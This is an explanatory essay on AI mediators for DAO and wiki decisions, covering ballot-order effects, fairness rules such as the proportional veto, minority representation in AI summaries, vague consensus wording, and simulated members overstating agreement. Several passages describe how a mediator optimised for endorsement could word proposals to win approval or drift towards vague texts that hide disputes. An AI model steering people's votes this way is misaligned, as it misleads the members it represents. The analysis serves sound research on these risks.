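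A mediator that drafted the ballot would take over some of the proposal author's power, since it would choose the options, their wording and their order. It would have no tokens and cast no visible vote, so there is no reason to expect the option it favours to have a 58.8-point advantage. But order could still matter: after the researchers removed the authors' own votes, the author's choice had an advantage of 42.4 points when it came first on the ballot and 17.6 points when it didn't. This is only a correlation, but it is a good reason not to let a mediator always list its preferred compromise first.

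A model that learned to write proposals from past examples could also learn to word them in ways that encourage approval. A mediator shouldn't do this, because it has to represent members who want to reject the plan. At a minimum, the ballot should let those members vote against it. By the researchers' initial keyword count, 1,945 proposals had an option to approve but none to reject.

### Which remedies would help?

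Getting drafts from several models would protect a group against one model's peculiarities, but the evidence suggests that many biases are shared and so would not cancel out. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, all three models distorted nearly every measure in the same direction, and no two had significant effects in opposite directions. The three models that revised the student essays also moved them the same way. Before choosing its models, a group can use *IssueBench* (2025), a set of about 2.5 million writing requests on 212 political issues, to check for such shared leanings.

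Asking for drafts that differ on a specific point would be more useful. One draft could fund the audit this quarter, another could set a condition, and a third could invite bids first. Members would then choose between real alternatives instead of three versions of the same compromise. Tessler and colleagues write that the Habermas Machine had no mechanism to ensure this kind of variety beyond preventing exact duplicates. They suggest that drafts should explore different framings and compromises, while the set reflects the balance of opinion in the group. Somebody would still have to decide which differences matter, and members would have more to read.

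A narrower problem is that a model may give some opinions more influence because of where they appear in its input. The group can easily test for this by running the mediator on the same opinions in the original order and in reverse, several times each because drafts vary from run to run. If "this quarter" appears mainly when its supporters come first, the order is affecting the result. But a model that writes "when finances allow" in both orders will pass the test, however strong its preference for vague wording. Balietti and colleagues suggest randomising the order of options on the ballot itself, apart from default ones.

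Telling the model to avoid bias may not be enough. When Röttger and colleagues added a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position, the distortion towards extremity fell only from 7.4 to 6.2 points, a drop that could have been chance. A method called reranking worked better. The model wrote several drafts, and two other models, trained on human ratings, helped to select the one that seemed closest to the writer's position. This cut the distortion to 3.4 points, but people then preferred the AI version to their own only 49 per cent of the time, down from 59 per cent, probably because it also sounded less clear and confident.

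That trade-off is a problem for mediators like the Habermas Machine, which choose drafts by how much members are likely to endorse them. If people like text that overstates their position, these mediators may favour drafts that do so. A mediator could also score each draft for faithfulness to the members' opinions, but it might then have to offer a text that fewer people like.

Most communities would try human editing first. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator could edit the machine's drafts before the group sees them. This would make someone responsible for the wording, but it would also bring back that person's own leanings. Advising people to read carefully probably won't help much. When Röttger and colleagues warned writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, the writers edited no more often than before.

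Editors may do better with a specific checklist. For each commitment in the draft, they could note who has to act, by when, at what cost and under what conditions, and then look for the opinions that support each answer. In the audit example, asking "by when?" would show that the draft has no deadline, although four of seven members wanted one. People from both sides should do this separately before they discuss the draft, because an editor who is happy with the vague version has little reason to point out what it lacks.

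## Whether the shared text favours the majority

A draft can state every amount and deadline clearly and still unfairly favour one side. Majority dominance means that the larger or more powerful side has more than its fair share of influence over the text. People disagree about what a fair share is, so whether a text shows majority dominance depends on the standard used.

### Three standards of fair weight

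Under proportional weight, a side's influence should match its share of the group. If 30 per cent of members oppose a plan, their opinions should account for about 30 per cent of the group statement's position. Researchers can estimate the minority weight, which is the share of a statement's position attributable to minority opinions.

A second standard protects the worst-off member by choosing the text that the least satisfied member minds least, even if everyone else prefers another. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare under them. Tessler and colleagues report that a predecessor of the Habermas Machine was tested with rules ranging from one that weighed everyone's preferences equally to one that considered only the most dissenting participant. Blair and Larson's proposed method also aims to protect the worst-off.

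Weighting views by the strength of their arguments gives influence to good reasons, however few people offer them. Wikipedia's closers are supposed to work this way, but it is doubtful that the Habermas Machine does. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) describes a talk at which Jose L. Marti of Pompeu Fabra University asked whether the machine helps people agree through reasoned argument or only refines common ground they already have. Tessler replied that the approach is "minimally deliberative". Zaghouani cites a related objection from Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus. If Volpe is right, a machine that maximises endorsement has a different goal from Habermas's.

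These standards conflict in the Port Alder dispute, in which eight editors wanted to keep the old name and four wanted the new one, Port Senna. Proportional weight would give those four a third of the influence, but a title can't be divided that way. Strength of argument favours the new name outright, because its supporters had the recent sources. To protect the worst-off editor, a mediator would have to look for a title that nobody strongly opposes, and there may not be one.

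### Who counts as the majority

In a token-voting DAO, the majority is whoever controls most of the tokens cast, and that can be one person. In February 2022, after a failed first attempt, a member of Build Finance, a DAO that funded new ventures, gathered enough tokens to pass a proposal that let them issue new tokens. The member then sold the DAO's holdings and issued more than a billion tokens, gaining about $470,000. The other members lost all control over the DAO.

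The attacker didn't need anyone's agreement, so better drafting wouldn't have stopped this takeover. A mediator that weighted opinions by token holdings would have treated everyone else's objections as a minority view.

In a wiki dispute, the majority means most of the editors who take part. These participants noticed the dispute and had time for it, so they may not be typical of editors in general.

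In a DAO, "protecting the minority" could therefore mean protecting small holders, who may be most of the members, or protecting a large holder whom they outnumber. Whoever sets up the mediator has to decide which meaning applies and should tell the members.

### How the rule picks the winner

Suppose a DAO with five members is hiring a contractor for $100,000. Draft A pays everything at the start, draft B pays half at the start and half on delivery, and draft C pays everything on delivery. Three members rank the drafts A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them C, B, A. One of those two holds 60 of the DAO's 100 tokens, and the other four members hold 10 each.

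| Rule | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | A beats both other drafts by 3 to 2 | A |
| Best worst rank | A and C are each somebody's last choice; nobody ranks B below second | B |
| Token-weighted voting | C beats both other drafts by 70 tokens to 30 | C |

The Schulze rule, which the Habermas Machine uses, would also pick A. So the contractor could get $100,000, $50,000 or nothing up front, depending only on how the DAO counts the same five rankings.

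A rule can only choose among the drafts the model writes. If the model leaves out the compromise and writes only A and C, a one-person-one-vote rule still picks A and token weighting still picks C. The rule that protects the worst-off now produces a tie, because each draft is somebody's last choice. Members who never saw the compromise may not realise that it was possible.

The predicted rankings also have to be right. Tessler and colleagues warn that the Habermas Machine's predictions could be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. In this example, if the model mistook just one of A's three supporters for a supporter of C, C would win by 3 to 2. The researchers suggest showing members their predicted rankings and letting them correct the errors.

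Chooi and colleagues propose a standard that gives minorities a veto in proportion to their size, called the proportional veto core. A group can block a draft if its members all prefer enough of the other drafts to it:

share of all drafts that the group prefers > 1 − group's share of the members

The two members who want payment on delivery are 40 per cent of the DAO, so they can block A if they prefer more than 60 per cent of the drafts to it. They prefer B and C, two-thirds of the drafts, so they block A. The other three members can block C if they prefer more than 40 per cent of the drafts to it. They prefer A and B, so they block C. Neither side can block B, so B wins.

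With only one dissenter among the five, A wins instead. For B to win, that person would have to prefer more than 80 per cent of the drafts to A, and they prefer only two-thirds. The rule based on the worst rank would still choose B, even with one dissenter in a thousand.

Communities could use this veto without complicated software. If there is one more draft than members, each member in turn can strike the remaining draft they like least, and the last one left wins. In a large community, randomly chosen members could do the striking. Chooi and colleagues prove that the number of drafts needed depends on how closely the result must meet the standard, not on the number of members.

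The veto protects people less well when its strength depends on how many tokens they hold. In the example, A's three supporters hold 30 per cent of the tokens, so they would have to prefer more than 70 per cent of the drafts to C to block it. They prefer only two-thirds, so they can't. The veto also protects a minority less well if it dislikes most of the model's drafts, because it will rarely prefer enough of them to block any particular draft. Chooi and colleagues therefore say that the mix of drafts should be broadly acceptable to members.

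### Minority weight in the Habermas Machine

In the three main groups of experiments with the Habermas Machine, members disagreed at the start in 803 of 1,047 rounds. Tessler and colleagues used these rounds to estimate minority weight by calculating where each statement lay between the majority's opinions and the minority's, on the same "agree" to "disagree" line as in their slant test.

Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and rose to 0.36 after the critique round. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority criticises it, and the revision then moves towards the minority.

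By the proportional standard, the first statements were fair on average and the revised ones slightly favoured the minority. But Chooi and colleagues point out that a fair average doesn't guarantee fairness in any particular group. If minorities had a weight of 0.58 in half the groups and zero in the other half, the average would still be 0.29. The groups also had no more than five members, so a minority was only one or two people. The result is weak evidence of how three dissenters would fare in a thread of a hundred.

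Members' own opinions shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. This is compatible with the finding about minority weight, which describes the text rather than how many people changed sides.

A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Put the majority's average opinion at +1 and the minority's at −1, with zero as the neutral point:

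position of the statement = (1 − minority weight) × (+1) + minority weight × (−1)

A minority weight of 0.29 puts the statement at +0.42, and a weight of 0.36 puts the revised statement at +0.28, which is closer to the minority but still on the majority's side. A minority member who moves all the way to the revised statement therefore changes sides and enlarges the majority, while a majority member who does the same becomes more moderate but stays on the same side.

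This explains how the two results fit together, but it doesn't prove that the text caused the shift. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups that saw more statements on the majority's side moved further towards the majority, and found no relationship (b = 0.058, P = 0.37). Groups may have shifted because the majority had more persuasive arguments.

The raw figures probably understate the pull towards the majority. In a group split 4–1, four people could join the minority and only one could join the majority. If everyone were equally likely to switch, minorities would grow more often than majorities, but in the experiments majorities grew more often.

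People may join the majority for good reasons, so a growing majority doesn't by itself show majority dominance. But a community that uses a mediator for every dispute should record members' opinions before and after mediation, or it may not know how many people originally disagreed.

### Minority views in summaries of large discussions

A mediator for a busy forum would have to read hundreds of opinions instead of five. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, tested how well language models summarise discussions of that size. They collected 300 opinions from people in the United States on each of ten questions, covering subjects such as tipping, refugees and health insurance. Five models, including GPT-5, wrote 750 summaries of different subsets of these opinions.

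Another 4,500 people then judged the summaries, with six people rating each one. They first wrote their own opinion, then rated how well the summary represented their perspective and how informative and neutral it was, and said whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on these ratings to predict how someone with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They then used it to score summaries from 18 language models.

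To study minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Every model's summaries represented those who said yes less well than the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for the question about the Trump administration's tariffs and about 0.02 for the one about how AI had changed people's lives. For comparison, the best and worst models' overall scores differed by 0.07.

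The researchers also looked at all ten questions, this time using software to pick out unusual opinions. The average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 when they picked opinions at random. The gap was similar for all 18 models, so switching models probably wouldn't have helped much. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Whether this gap shows majority dominance depends on the standard used to judge the summary. A summary that protected the worst-off would have no such gap. But a proportional summary gives less space to a view that fewer people hold, so those people may well feel less represented. To test whether a summary is proportional, the researchers would have to compare each view's share of the text with its share of the participants. People can also be wrong about whether they are in a minority.

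The introduction to Zhu and colleagues' paper lists sensitivity to the order of opinions among its findings, but the test in the appendix doesn't support this. They gave two models 500 or 1,000 comments and checked whether those in some positions were better represented. The scores went up and down without a consistent pattern. On this evidence, people who comment early in a long thread don't get an advantage from the model, though they may still influence those who comment later.

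AI judges are a more serious problem. When Zhu and colleagues asked ordinary chatbots to rate the summaries, the correlation with people's ratings never exceeded 0.4 on any measure (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship). DeliberationJudge reached only about 0.48. The minority gap is based on DeliberationJudge's scores, so part of it could come from that model's errors on unusual opinions. To check whether a summary covers the minority, a DAO or wiki would therefore do better to ask the dissenters than to rely on a chatbot.

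### When a model speaks for a dissenter

Dissenters may not speak up if the majority has power over them. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways a model could help them. The researchers put 96 Korean participants into 24 chat groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group had to choose a contractor and a team leader for promotion. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bolder one. The researchers told juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation, so disagreement seemed risky.

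Each group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, a chatbot posted its own counterarguments to the majority view every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the chatbot private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel, so the researchers expected it to protect juniors better than an anonymous comment, which would reveal that someone in the group disagreed.

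| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The counterarguments made juniors feel less marginalised and more satisfied. One said that because the chatbot also disagreed, they didn't feel like the only one standing out. The relayed messages had the opposite effect. Seniors found it easy to dismiss a chatbot ("It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it"), and juniors then saw their own arguments ignored. Some also disliked the chatbot's rephrasing or struggled with the wait before it posted.

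Neither design gave juniors more power over the outcome. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports that the final decision matched the seniors' preference in 80 per cent of cases across all conditions. The counterarguments made juniors happier with the process, though they still usually didn't get the outcome they wanted. A community that judged its mediator only by satisfaction surveys could mistake higher satisfaction for greater influence.

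The experiment had only about 12 juniors in each AI condition, and they defended opinions the researchers had assigned them. Nobody adopted the chatbot's text, so the chatbot wasn't a mediator. When it relayed messages, it acted more like a secret AI delegate for the junior. In the Habermas Machine, private critiques also reach the group through a model, but everybody knows the text is based on members' opinions.

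That difference may matter in a DAO, where a contractor might hesitate to criticise a large holder whose votes they need. A mediator could write "two members object to paying in advance" without naming them. Readers would then know the objection came from people, which makes it harder to dismiss as a chatbot's idea. But in a very small group, readers might guess who the two were.

### Several statements instead of one

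A group doesn't always need a single text. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that represents opinions with a set of statements, called a slate. Each statement can express a whole point of view, so the minority doesn't have to fit its position into the majority's.

Suppose five statements must represent 100 people, one for every 20. A language model first looks for a statement that some group of 20 would rate as highly as possible. The method adds it to the slate, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search among the other 80. If 60 people share one view and 20 share another, the larger group will get about three statements and the smaller group one, while a group of five is not guaranteed a statement of its own.

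Fish and colleagues call their standard balanced justified representation. It requires a way to match every statement to an equal number of people so that no large enough group (here, 20 or more people) would all give some missing statement a certain rating or higher while all rating their matched statements below that level. The method would always meet this standard if the model predicted people's ratings perfectly and found the best possible statements, but in practice it does neither.

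In a pilot on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues produced five statements from the opinions of 100 US residents and tested them on another 100. The researchers matched each person in the second group with one statement, and 84 said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one felt less than "well" represented. But each person was rating a statement chosen to suit them, so these figures don't show that people agreed with the other four statements or with each other.

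The amount of space each view gets also matters. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, extended the method to work with a word limit. In their example, nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite. A slate with one short statement for each side would represent everybody but make the sides look equally popular. Their proportional standard would give nine-tenths of the space to the larger side, or 180 words of a 200-word summary.

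Under Wikipedia's standard, articles should give views space according to how prominent they are in reliable sources, not how many editors hold them. A proportional slate would therefore suit a summary of a talk-page discussion better than the article itself.

A slate can't replace a decision in a DAO either, because the DAO can't pay a contractor both in advance and on delivery. But the slate could show members the main positions before anybody drafts a proposal, or supply options for the ballot. It may not contain a compromise, though. In the earlier example, a slate of two statements might express the views behind A and C without mentioning B, so somebody would still have to ask the mediator for a compromise draft.

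### Does extra weight reward obstruction?

Rules that protect minorities can give people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose four DAO members want to spend $100,000 on a project and a fifth wants to spend $50,000. A mediator that protects the worst-off member would propose $75,000, because that leaves nobody more than $25,000 from their preferred amount. If the fifth member claims to want no spending, the same rule proposes $50,000, which is what that member actually wanted. A mediator that proposed the median of the five amounts would choose $100,000 either way.

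Critique rounds could have a similar problem if the mediator gives way to whoever complains most. But members generally preferred the revised statements, so the majority doesn't seem to have resented the increase in minority weight from 0.29 to 0.36. Minorities may also have had more to add because the first statement already covered most of what the majority wanted. However, the statements weren't binding, so participants had little reason to bluff, and the experiments didn't test what would happen if an objection could win somebody $50,000.

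The obstruction objection is strongest against protecting the worst-off, because that standard can give one person as much power as half the group. It is much weaker against the proportional veto. With ten drafts, one member of a five-person group can block only the draft they rank last, however strongly they complain. They could still misuse the veto, for example by ranking a popular compromise last to improve their favourite's chances. On a wiki, they could also gain more vetoes by using several accounts.

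The mediator could also weigh objectors' reasons instead of their persistence. It could ask them what change would satisfy them and why, and give less weight to anyone who refuses to answer. This would suit Wikipedia, but if the model decides which reasons are good, it is partly acting as a judge.

I think the objection is a good reason to limit minority power, but not to leave everything to the majority. For questions of preference, such as how much to spend, proportional weight is a sensible default. Strength of argument is a better standard for questions of fact, because one member who has found a security flaw should count for more than ten who haven't looked. Protecting the worst-off is most justified when a decision could seriously harm a particular member and the group can't reverse it.

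## Agreed texts that hide a dispute

In apparent agreement, people endorse a text but differ about what it commits them to. This can happen even when the text gives each side its fair share of influence. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a workplace example. A technical lead tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before debugging some software, and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old tool called Lua-Torch, but the engineer spends the week on its modern successor, PyTorch, and neither notices the misunderstanding until the work goes wrong.

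It is easy to confuse apparent agreement with other outcomes. Suppose half of a DAO's members want to spend its reserves on attracting users, and the other half want it to live on its fee income:

| Outcome | What has happened | Possible text |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | Each side has given something up and knows what | "The DAO will spend up to $100,000 of its reserves on attracting users." |
| Settled disagreement | The sides still differ but accept a fair record of how | "Members agree to fund security. They disagree about spending reserves." |
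| Pseudoconsensus | Some members object but go along under social pressure | Any of these |
| Apparent agreement | Members sincerely endorse the text but read it differently | "The DAO will support sustainable growth." |

Members who give in to pressure know that they object, so a secret ballot can expose pseudoconsensus. It doesn't reveal apparent agreement, because those members would vote yes in private too. The Habermas Machine keeps its participants apart, and Tessler and colleagues report that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But people who never talk to each other can't find out that they read "sustainable" differently.

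Vague wording can be useful. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that diplomats leave clauses open on purpose so that states with different interests can sign. A flexible term can also hold a coalition together. If everyone knows that a clause is open, they have only postponed the dispute. The clause becomes a problem when it hides the dispute from members who think the question is settled.

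### How a mediator can end up writing vague text

A mediator rewarded for endorsement has several easy ways to please both halves of this DAO. It can choose a word that suits everyone, such as "sustainable". It can add a condition that each side expects to work in its favor, such as "the DAO may use its reserves when market conditions justify it". Or it can leave out the reserves and write about members' shared goals. Even if the model isn't aiming for vagueness, a draft that avoids the argument may have an advantage when the model writes many drafts and keeps the one that members seem most likely to endorse.

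The problem could get worse as groups grow. Suppose each member has a 5 per cent chance of objecting to any specific commitment, independently of the others. In a group of five, the chance that nobody objects is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. In a group of 100, it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. A mediator that kept only the commitments nobody objected to would have to remove almost all of them. Majority voting reduces this problem, because a text can win despite some objections.

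The Habermas Machine's statements were informative in small groups, but Tessler and colleagues warn that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland ones. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages. People could inspect the statements at every stage, but each stage could also lose details.

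Human groups have similar problems. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) describes how expert panels can drift towards general statements that leave out the conditions and caveats experts consider important. *Agora* (2026) presents a tool for practising consensus-finding. Its scoring guide gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that may have high support but low quality.

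### Does vague wording win more support?

The best available test gives a surprising answer. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, treat a text as ambiguous if people disagree about how it applies to concrete cases. Raters say whether the text permits each case, and the researchers calculate:

disagreement on a case = 4 × share who say yes × share who say no

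The result is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if they split evenly. The text's ambiguity score is the average over all the cases. Raters also say whether the text prohibits each case, so that the score can account for raters who can't tell either way.

Dong and colleagues used language models to rate the ambiguity of statements from four public discussions on Pol.is, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. The more ambiguous statements did not get more support across both main opinion groups. The researchers also rated statements from the Habermas Machine experiments, where fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements, more people slightly agreed or were neutral, and about the same share disagreed. Vague wording seems to have weakened support without reducing opposition.

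The finding is only a correlation, and the simulated raters are an imperfect substitute for people. The researchers compared simulated and human raters only on university speech policies, where their scores correlated at 0.48. Still, the finding weakens the claim that a mediator will always gain support by being vague.

A vague draft can still pass when members have no alternative to compare it with, as in the security audit example. Binding votes in DAOs are often yes-or-no, so slight agreement counts as much as strong agreement.

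Three of the same researchers had earlier taken a different view, based on practical experience. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how about 120 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used a language model to help draft joint statements. The researchers write that people typically agree more easily on abstract statements than on concrete ones. Their results are mixed. At least 96 per cent of each side supported both peoples' right to self-determination, which leaves open where any border would run. But at least 92 per cent supported the much more specific goals of an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages.

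### When the dispute comes back

Suppose the DAO has ten members, who all adopt the mandate to "support sustainable growth". Nobody asks which payments it permits. The table shows how each member would have answered that question, and how each would have responded to a clearer mandate: "The DAO may pay for marketing and security, but only out of fee income."

| Payment of $50,000 | "Sustainable growth" permits it | The clearer mandate permits it |
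|---|---|---|
| Rewards for new users, from reserves | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Conference sponsorship, from fee income | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Security audit, from fee income | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

By the formula above, the vague mandate scores 1, 0.84 and 0.64 on the three payments, an average of 0.83. The clearer mandate averages 0.12. It might not pass, because the five members who want to spend reserves could vote against it, but then the DAO would at least know about the dispute.

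With the vague mandate, the dispute returns when somebody asks for money. Both supporters and opponents of the rewards can point to the unanimous vote. If a committee controls the treasury, it decides what the mandate means, and the DAO may be unable to recover any money the committee pays out.

National votes can have the same problem. In 1995, Quebec narrowly rejected sovereignty in a referendum. According to Dong and colleagues, the wording left real doubt about what a "yes" would have authorised. Canada later passed the Clarity Act, which lets the House of Commons judge before a vote whether such a question is clear enough.

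Payout disputes in prediction markets, where people bet on future events, provide some evidence that agreed texts can hide disagreement. Traders accept a contract's rules when they bet but may later disagree about which side won. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) reports disputes in 1,634 of 529,408 markets, or 0.31 per cent. The contracts' text predicted these disputes only weakly, since the 5 per cent of markets that looked riskiest at launch contained 27.4 per cent of them.

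*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market that settles disputed outcomes through a system called UMA. It attributes disputes mainly to later events, such as conflicting news reports, rather than to poorly written rules. Careful drafting therefore can't prevent every dispute. But these contracts usually cover a narrow question about one event, so their low dispute rate is a poor guide to how often people would dispute a mandate as broad as "sustainable growth".

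On a wiki, a single verb can hide a dispute. Suppose editors disagree about whether a lift manufacturer fixed its faulty brakes, and a mediator proposes the sentence "The company addressed the safety complaints in 2021." Some editors take "addressed" to mean "solved" and others "replied to", so both sides accept the sentence and discussion on the talk page stops.

Six months later, an editor shortens the article's introduction and writes that the company "solved its safety problems in 2021". The argument starts again, and now each side thinks the other has broken an agreement. A better sentence would be "In 2021, the company replied to the complaints and said it had replaced the brakes." If reliable sources disagree about whether the new brakes worked, the article can report that too. Editors can undo the change, but the dispute may recur whenever somebody new rewrites the sentence.

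Chatbots could make such misunderstandings last longer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* warns that a model might interpret a word like "equality" differently for different users, who would then keep using the word while believing they agree. The same could happen to members who each ask a chatbot what "sustainable growth" permits.

### When language models stand in for members

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) gives communities a good reason not to trust the result of trying a draft on simulated members before real ones vote. The study used the Wason task, a logic puzzle in which people see four cards and must decide which to turn over to test a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". For this rule, the right answer is to turn over any card showing a vowel or an odd number.

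Shao took 100 recorded discussions of the puzzle and created one AI agent for each participant. Each agent started with the answer its human counterpart had chosen before the discussion. The agents all used the same DeepSeek model, in either chat or reasoning mode. Shao counted how often everyone in a group finished with the same answer.

| | Groups in full agreement |
|---|---|
| Humans | 51.1% |
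| Agents in chat mode | 85.2% |
| Agents in reasoning mode | 95.6% |

These figures cover the 45 groups in which every human spoke. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but the planned comparison of all 100 groups showed a larger gap. That larger gap was partly artificial, because about a fifth of the people never posted and the scoring carried forward their old answers, while the agents almost always spoke. A second model, Qwen3-14B, also agreed more often than people did when Shao compared all 100 groups.

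The agents' agreement was a poor sign that they were right. To stop the model from recalling the puzzle's well-known answer, Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern". In reasoning mode, 98.7 per cent of the groups still reached full agreement, and 74 per cent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

Instructing the agents to stay in role made them agree less often. In chat mode, full agreement across all 100 groups fell from 98.7 to 81.7 per cent. Reminding them every turn of their starting position brought no further improvement.

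A DAO that tested a proposal on simulated members could therefore expect far more agreement than it would get from real ones. It couldn't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the error may depend on the question. In a small test based on 20 people in a Japanese classroom discussing the ethics of using AI in hiring, the agents converged less than the people had. Shao's results are also a reason to be cautious about mediators tested only on simulated participants.

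Simulated members are also likely to miss hidden disputes. Liu and colleagues had models look for disagreements that other models had planted in invented conversations. They scored each model from 0 to 100, based on how many disagreements it found and how many of its questions were useful. GPT-5.4 scored 49.5 with only the transcript and the speakers' public profiles, and 82 when it was also given their private goals and assumptions. An agent based on a member's forum posts would usually lack that private information.

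### The case against aiming for agreement

Some critics think the Habermas Machine has the wrong goal. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that people deliberate partly to work out what they should want, by giving reasons to others who can challenge them. The machine instead takes preferences people formed elsewhere and looks for a text that satisfies them. Members may reflect alone, but they never have to defend a view to somebody who rejects it.

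Palomo Hernández also objects that the process can't end with people discovering that two positions are irreconcilable, because the machine has failed if it doesn't produce an agreement. On this reading of Habermas, people should be open to agreement but needn't reach it, and both the procedure and any result should remain open to challenge.

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand each other's values, so a process that removes them may lose something important. Because the Habermas Machine experiments didn't measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other, Sætra thinks they can't show whether the machine helps people engage with each other or only creates "the illusion of consensus".

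The peacebuilders' project shows what direct discussion can add. Israeli Jewish participants had said that they would not accept "justification" of the attack on 7 October 2023. When a small group of Israelis and Palestinians reviewed this statement, some worried that it would stop people from explaining why the attack had happened. After talking it through, the group agreed that justifying the attack meant claiming it was morally right, while explaining it meant analysing its causes. A vote on the original wording probably wouldn't have produced this distinction.

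Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground doesn't have to mean full agreement. A mediator could write "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which would give members an agenda for their next discussion. People might also accept a result they disagree with because the process was fair. The machine's texts are only proposals, which people can criticise or reject.

They also defend keeping members apart, since people may be more honest when others can't judge them. They concede that this makes it harder to build trust and empathy, and that an agreed policy may be hard to carry out without trust. But face-to-face meetings leave out most of the people a decision affects.

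The critics are largely right about the system the researchers tested, which always produced a winning statement. But participants' opinions did change, though not through argument with each other, so the critics go too far in saying that the system treats preferences as fixed. The reply is more convincing about what a mediator could do. Members of a DAO or wiki already argue in public, so a mediator that worked from their discussion without replacing it would avoid part of the problem.

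### Dissent notes, test questions and "no consensus"

A dissent note is a short record of remaining disagreements that stays attached to the agreed text. The note for the DAO's mandate might read, "Five members think this allows spending from reserves, and five think it doesn't." Neither side could then claim unanimous support for its reading. The people who disagree should approve the note's wording, or the mediator could misrepresent them again. On a wiki, the note would belong on the talk page, because the article has to follow its sources. Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI could help combine dissenting notes, but they haven't tested this.

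Members can write a note only about disagreements they know they have. To find hidden disagreements, Liu and colleagues have a model read the discussion and write multiple-choice questions, which each participant answers separately. If two people choose different answers, they may have found a hidden dispute. The DAO could ask, "May the committee pay for user rewards out of reserves?" and offer the answers "yes", "no" and "the mandate doesn't say". If members split evenly between yes and no, the mediator would have to revise the text before the vote.

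The researchers tried this after 18 real work meetings with 43 participants. A small model they trained for the task found an average of 2.89 unvoiced disagreements per meeting that participants confirmed, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4. Even the trained model found only about half of the disagreements that the three tested models found between them. The researchers didn't check whether the human teams made better decisions afterwards.

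Asking members about concrete cases is safer than asking a chatbot whether a text is clear. Dong and colleagues invented some policies that sounded clear but would divide people, and others that sounded vague but wouldn't. When they asked a model to rate the policies' ambiguity, it ranked them in nearly the reverse of the intended order. The researchers designed the test to expose this weakness, but a mediator that writes confident prose could accidentally produce texts that sound clear but would divide people.

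These questions take up members' time, and a badly chosen one could start an argument about a case that will never arise. Liu and colleagues also warn against writing questions to manufacture disagreement. A few questions about who pays, how much and from which fund would probably be enough for most proposals. The prediction-market data modestly supports this approach. Among contracts with clauses about unusual cases, those that covered more cases had fewer disputes.

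A mediator should also be able to report no consensus, as editors who close Wikipedia discussions can. A system rewarded only for endorsement is unlikely to use this option, so the group should decide in advance when it applies. For example, the group could require the mediator to report no consensus on a commitment if more than a quarter of members interpret it differently from the rest.

This rule would favour people who like things as they are, because a DAO would make no payment and a wiki would usually keep its existing text. They could even block a clause by pretending to misunderstand it. The group can limit this problem by separating the parts of a proposal. In the example, the DAO could approve the security audit now and vote separately on whether to spend its reserves.

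## Who can check the mediator and who controls it

Members can check a draft for missing deadlines, neglected minorities and hidden disputes, but they can't tell from the draft alone what caused a problem. If a DAO's mediator leaves out a deadline that many members asked for, the operator (whoever set up and runs the mediator) may have told the model to avoid firm dates. The model may instead have dropped the deadline for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Or a thousand people may have commented, and no one knows how many wanted a deadline.

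### Three kinds of opacity

Hidden instructions are the easiest problem to fix, because the operator can publish them along with the exact model version. Training data is harder to inspect. *Democracy as a scaled collective intelligence process* (Parent, 2026) points out that AI companies tend to treat it as a trade secret, so outsiders can't check what a model learned from.

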